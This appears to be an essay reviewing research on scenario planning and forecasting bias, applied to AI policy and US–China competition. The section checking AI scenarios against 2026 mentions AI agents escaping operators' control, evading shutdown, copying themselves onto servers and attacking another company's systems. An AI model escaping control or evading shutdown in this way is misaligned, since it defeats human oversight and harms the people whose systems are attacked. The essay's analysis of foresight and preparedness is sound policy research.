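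Phadnis and colleagues tested professionals who make or advise on long-term investment decisions, including transport executives and government planners. A state transport department and an ocean port each chose about 15 possible investments, such as highways and rail lines, to meet freight needs over the next 30 years. The experts said whether the agency should make each investment and how sure they were. They then spent part of a day working on one randomly assigned scenario and the rest discussing all of the scenarios.

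The experts changed 55% of their judgements at the transport department and about 70% at the port, counting changes in either the recommendation or their confidence in it. Yet their overall confidence hardly changed, and at the port it averaged 81% both before and after. This isn't necessarily a failure, since an expert who learns something should become surer about some investments and less sure about others. But it suggests that scenarios do not generally reduce overconfidence.

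In *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019) found that reading scenarios made forecasts less accurate. They gave 68 business students graphs of past demand for six phones and tablets and asked them to forecast demand in the next period. About a third of the students saw only the graphs, while the others also read a best-case and a worst-case scenario for each product. The scenarios didn't reduce the students' overconfidence, and they increased the average forecasting error from about 17 units to 23 or 24, for products with a true average demand of 125.

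The students seemed to believe whichever scenario matched the latest sales figure and disregard the other. If sales had just risen, the optimistic scenario looked right to them, even though the rise was random. They still rated the scenarios above 4 out of 5 for usefulness in forecasting. Officials who say an exercise helped them could also sincerely believe it and be wrong.

The experiment was a harsh test because Goodwin and colleagues generated the demand figures at random around a fixed average. The scenarios therefore gave students no useful information about demand. A good scenario about China would contain useful information, though officials would still have to work out which parts to believe.

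### How stories distort probabilities

Even professional forecasters can judge a detailed story more likely than a simple one. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then break off. The typical estimate was 0.14% in the first group and 0.47% in the second, even though an invasion followed by a break can't be more likely than a break alone. The second story seemed more likely because the invasion gave people a reason to expect the break.

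AI scenarios often contain long chains of events. If a scenario has five steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole scenario has only a 33% chance of happening, even though each step looks likely.

Schoemaker thought scenario planning worked by using this error against overconfidence. A manager who considers a future almost impossible may take it seriously after hearing it told as a story. But this helps only people who were too sure to begin with. Someone who already takes many futures seriously may give all of them too much weight.

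Philip Tetlock tested scenario exercises on political experts for his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. According to Econlib (2006), he asked them to imagine different futures for Canada, including its break-up, and for the Japanese economy. Before the exercise, their probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100%. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158%. The experts also raised their estimates for events that never happened, which made their forecasts less accurate.

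The exercise harmed open-minded experts most when they worked on their own specialism. Experts who saw the world through one big theory dismissed the odder possibilities and avoided the mistake. The total of 158% is stronger evidence than the loss of accuracy, because probabilities that add up to 158% are wrong whatever happens. The loss of accuracy depended on Canada staying together, and the imaginative experts would have looked wise if it had broken up.

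An invented example shows how this could change a policy. An official thinks there is a 60% chance that Beijing's first priority is leading in AI, and a 40% chance that it is something else. A colleague asks her to imagine the alternatives one at a time and give each a probability:

| Beijing's first priority | Before | After imagining each alternative | Rescaled to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading in AI | 60% | 60% | 46% |
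| Using AI in industry | Part of the 40% | 35% | 27% |
| Avoiding loss of control | Part of the 40% | 20% | 15% |
| Anything else | Part of the 40% | 15% | 12% |
| Total | 100% | 130% | 100% |

She notices that her probabilities add up to 130% and divides each by 1.3, which lowers her estimate that China is racing from 60% to 46%. In the score table for Race, Resilience and Deal, Race had the highest expected value only when that probability was above about 47%, so she would drop Race even though she had learned nothing new about China.

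Her new estimate might still be better. People often forget possibilities lumped together as "something else", and if she had forgotten some, 40% was too low. If she had already considered them, she should keep the 60% and divide the remaining 40% among the alternatives. Before changing her estimate, she should be able to name a reason she had overlooked.

The order in which people read scenarios matters too. Anchoring means staying too close to the first estimate or story one meets, and Montgomery and Nelson warn that officials can anchor on one scenario even when they have several. The port experts' judgements moved towards the scenario they received. When they changed their minds about an investment, they became more favourable 63% of the time if it was useful in their scenario, and less favourable 69% of the time if it was wasteful. Some of this shift is what a scenario should produce,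 but the organisers had assigned the scenarios at random, so a different draw would have pushed the same experts another way.

A single scenario had the least effect on people who were already certain. They changed only about 36% of their judgements, compared with roughly 70% or more among everyone else. Phadnis and colleagues point out that the questionnaire could partly explain this, because someone who is already certain can't become any surer. Even so, the result is a poor sign for exercises that aim to make a government question its firmest assumption.

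### Do people choose better?

Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, ran an experiment with 252 graduate management students on framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. For example, a policy that "keeps half of America's lead" sounds better than one that "loses half of it". Scenario planning reduced the bias, and it improved decision quality more than traditional strategic planning tools did. However, Phadnis and colleagues note that the students rated the quality of their own decisions. The finding on framing is therefore stronger than the finding on quality.

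Phadnis and colleagues ran a third workshop, at a federal transport agency, to see whether scenarios make people prefer flexible plans. For each of 13 kinds of infrastructure, 27 experts chose among four options that ranged from committing to specific projects to just setting money aside. The share of answers favouring the least flexible option fell from 65% to 50%, while the share favouring the second most flexible option rose from 12% to 23%.

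This is encouraging for anyone who wants governments to hedge, but again there was no control group. The experts could see from the questionnaire which options were more flexible, and they had spent part of the day discussing which investments would work in many scenarios, so they could probably guess what the organisers hoped to find. Flexibility also has a cost, since an agency can't build a bridge with money it sets aside.

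Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) compared scenarios directly with forecasts in *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*. Participants had to recommend a way of managing a fishery with several goals and a very uncertain future, using software that presented the future either as scenarios or as forecasts. Both groups explored the options in similar ways, but the scenario group more often chose strategies that did well across the whole range of uncertainty. This seems to be largely because they paid more attention to the worst futures.

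The difference was statistically significant, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but it may still be small. Whether the scenario group chose better depends on how the choices are judged. An official who judges options by their worst cases would approve of the group's choices, while one who maximises expected value might think the group gave up too much to avoid an unlikely disaster.

Goodwin and colleagues could measure quality more objectively because they knew the true pattern of demand. Their students also decided how many of each product to make. Students without scenarios chose plans that would sell an average of 665 units out of a possible 696, compared with 628 and 643 for the two groups with scenarios. The scenario groups' plans were worse mainly because their forecasts were worse. The result applies most clearly to routine decisions with plenty of past data, for which few people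 would recommend scenario planning.

Evidence from real companies is harder to interpret. One field study that Phadnis and colleagues cite linked scenario planning to faster growth and higher profits, but successful companies may have more time and money for scenarios. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* gives the example of the delivery company UPS, where a scenario about a deregulated, globalised market persuaded managers to invest in retail shops. Most AI exercises have no documented change of decision like this one. But the example doesn't show what UPS would have done without the scenario or whether the shops were a good investment, and the article itself calls it anecdotal.

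### How the errors reach policy

Stories can influence national leaders. Montgomery and Nelson describe how Ronald Reagan became more determined to reduce nuclear dangers after watching *The Day After*, a film about nuclear war. A Pentagon briefing on American war plans had already made him sensitive to the risk, so the film was only part of the cause. Bill Clinton increased spending on biological defence after reading *The Cobra Event*, a novel whose premise Montgomery and Nelson consider biologically implausible.

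Both policies may have been good, since an implausible story can draw attention to a real weakness. But a president's attention can then depend on which film or novel happened to be vivid. Frightening stories are especially powerful because fear makes people focus on how bad an outcome would be and neglect how likely it is. Montgomery and Nelson's most serious example is the George W. Bush administration's "one percent doctrine", under which officials were to treat a threat with a 1% chance of being real as a certainty. They link it to the excessive alarm about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction.

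The way governments commission scenarios can make the problem worse. An agency that asks futurists to explore one particular threat gets detailed stories about it, and that threat then seems more likely than the ones nobody asked about. If the White House commissioned ten scenarios about Chinese theft of American models, officials would probably be more worried about Chinese theft after reading them, even if every author wrote that the stories were not predictions.

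Montgomery and Nelson advise using several varied scenarios, including ordinary ones, and having experts write them. They also want a "minimal rewrite of the future", without heroic assumptions about technology or how well organisations will adopt it. That rule would have been risky for long-range AI planning. When they published it in November 2020, no AI system could plan and carry out a cyberattack by itself, so a planner who applied the rule strictly to 2026 would have rejected a scenario like the Hugging Face attack. The rule makes more sense for a plan covering the next year or two, or for judging how quickly a government could buy and use a new system.

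### Reducing the errors

Goodwin's students each had two opposing scenarios but took account of only one, even though writing several scenarios is the usual remedy for anchoring. Goodwin and colleagues suggest giving the optimistic and pessimistic scenarios to separate groups, or appointing devil's advocates to make sure each scenario is considered fairly. They also cite research in which people who wrote their own scenarios became less overconfident. For the stay-ahead plan, one group could spend a morning on the "Expected race" scenario and another on "Shared alarm", without either knowing what the other was reading. Comparing their recommendations would show how much the scenario each group read had influenced them.

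Planners can guard against inflated probabilities by adding them up after the stories are finished and checking the total. It helps to start with broad categories, such as "racing" and "not racing", and then divide each category's probability among its branches.

Training people to use scenarios seems to help them forecast. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) tested this in a competition sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. In the first year, they randomly assigned about 1,600 volunteers to scenario training, probability training or no training. Each course took about 45 minutes. The volunteers then forecast real events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012.

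Scenario training taught people to imagine more futures, but also to avoid incoherent stories, predicting too much change, and assigning probabilities that add up to more than 100%. Probability training taught them to look for similar past cases and to average several estimates. Both groups forecast more accurately than people without training, and probability training helped more. Mellers and colleagues published average error scores for each training condition, covering three ways of working at three stages of a question. A simple average of the nine scores is about 5% lower with scenario training than with no training, and about 13% lower with probability training.

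These results are more reliable than Tetlock's about accuracy, because the study was randomised and covered 85 questions in its first year. They suggest that imagining more futures need not make forecasts worse if people also learn to keep their probabilities adding up to 100%. However, the study can't show which part of the course helped. Its questions also stayed open for only about three months on average, and forecasts about 2040 can't be scored yet.

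That is a good reason to combine long-range scenarios with scored forecasts of their early events. If a scenario has Chinese laboratories moving chips out of training in 2027, forecasters can estimate the probability of that and later check how well they did. Their scores will show whose judgement about such events deserves more weight, though not whether the rest of the scenario is right.

### Checking AI scenarios against 2026

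AI planners can also test old scenarios against real events. The table compares AI 2027, RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise and the UK government's latest scenario set with two events of 2026, the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and the US–China dialogue on AI. All three sources came out before the attack.

| Scenarios | A developer's own agents attack outside systems | The United States and China hold a dialogue on AI |
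|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 (April 2025) | Partial hit. The company finds that its Agent-2 could hack into servers and copy itself if it escaped, but it doesn't escape. | Partial hit. Both endings include a US–China deal, but in 2028 or later, with AI systems helping to negotiate it. |
| Robot Insurgency (October 2025) | Partial hit. Uncontrolled agents attack machines around the world, but they have no known owner or purpose. | Miss. Players wanted a private channel to Beijing, but the scenario didn't supply one. |
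| UK scenarios (June 2026) | Partial hit. In Open Frontier, AI systems sometimes escape their operators' control and evade shutdown. | Miss. The most cooperative future depends mainly on an agreement among allies. |

The results depend heavily on the wording of the test. All three scenarios pass if a hit means "AI systems might act outside their operators' control", but fail if it means "a developer's agents escape from a security test and break into another company to find the answers". The scenarios described the general danger but not the ordinary circumstances in which it appeared.

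A scenario's foresight also has to be judged against what was known when it was published. The UK scenarios came out in June 2026, a month after Trump and Xi had agreed to start talks, so leaving out a dialogue was more a choice than a failure of foresight. AI 2027 deserves only modest credit for including a US–China deal, because American and Chinese officials had already met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI, which made further talks plausible.

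The test is too easy in hindsight, because anyone who starts with an event that has happened and searches three long texts for something similar will probably find it. The test also leaves out everything in the scenarios that didn't happen, such as AI 2027's account of Beijing bringing its AI laboratories together in mid-2026. In a fairer version, someone would list possible events for 2027 now, including many that probably won't occur. Graders who didn't know the outcomes would then decide which events each scenario set contained. The sets would show foresight only if they contained a larger share of the events that happened than of the events that didn't.

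But planners write scenarios mainly to prepare for events rather than predict them, so a scenario's value also depends on what its readers would have prepared for. A laboratory that took Robot Insurgency seriously might have practised tracing an unknown group of agents back to its owner, which would have been useful in July. One that prepared only for AI 2027 would have concentrated on a brilliant model that hides its plans from its makers. It might have paid less attention to shared passwords and to a security test with the safeguards switched off.

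### Are institutions better prepared for surprises?

Health emergencies are among the few cases in which a government held an exercise and soon faced something similar. In December 2019, South Korea's disease control agency rehearsed a scenario in which a family returned from China with an unknown pneumonia. The team developed ways to identify and test for a new coronavirus, which it needed weeks later. This is good evidence that an exercise can prepare an institution, although the scenario was very close to the real event. South Korea had also had an outbreak of another coronavirus in 2015, so its officials had strong reasons to prepare anyway.

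Cygnus, a large British exercise on pandemic influenza held in 2016, showed that the country's plans were not good enough for a severe pandemic, but much of the work it called for was unfinished when COVID-19 arrived. The American Dark Winter exercise of 2001, in which players faced a smallpox attack, had also shown that hospitals had too little spare capacity and that state and federal officials would disagree over policy. Both exercises revealed real weaknesses, but fixing them was a separate task that a scenario cannot accomplish.

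*Looking back on looking forward*, a review for the European Environment Agency, gives several reasons why well-made scenarios can fail to affect policy. They may contain information that officials don't need, lack support from the people who matter, or have no settled place in the organisation. The review also notes a shortage of research on the subject.

A scenario exercise can make an institution less willing to change. *Scenario planning interventions in organizations* argues that managers under stress protect themselves by playing down threats to their current strategy. If an exercise confronts them with futures in which the strategy fails but doesn't help them find an acceptable alternative, they may go back to playing down the threat and hold on to the strategy more firmly. An official who spends a day on runaway superintelligence and leaves with nothing useful to do might react the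 same way. Exercise designers can reduce this risk by including at least one response that players have the authority and budget to start the following week.

None of these cases tests whether scenarios prepare an institution for an actor that nobody expected. Governments already listed pandemics as a risk, and even the Korean team was practising for a familiar kind of threat. A government could test this directly with unannounced drills. If 40 public agencies used AI agents in important work, it could randomly choose 20 to go through a scenario exercise, wait six months, and then give all 40 a simulated incident caused by an actor that the exercise had left out. Graders who didn't know which agencies had taken part would measure how long each one took to notice the problem, isolate the affected systems and restore its services.
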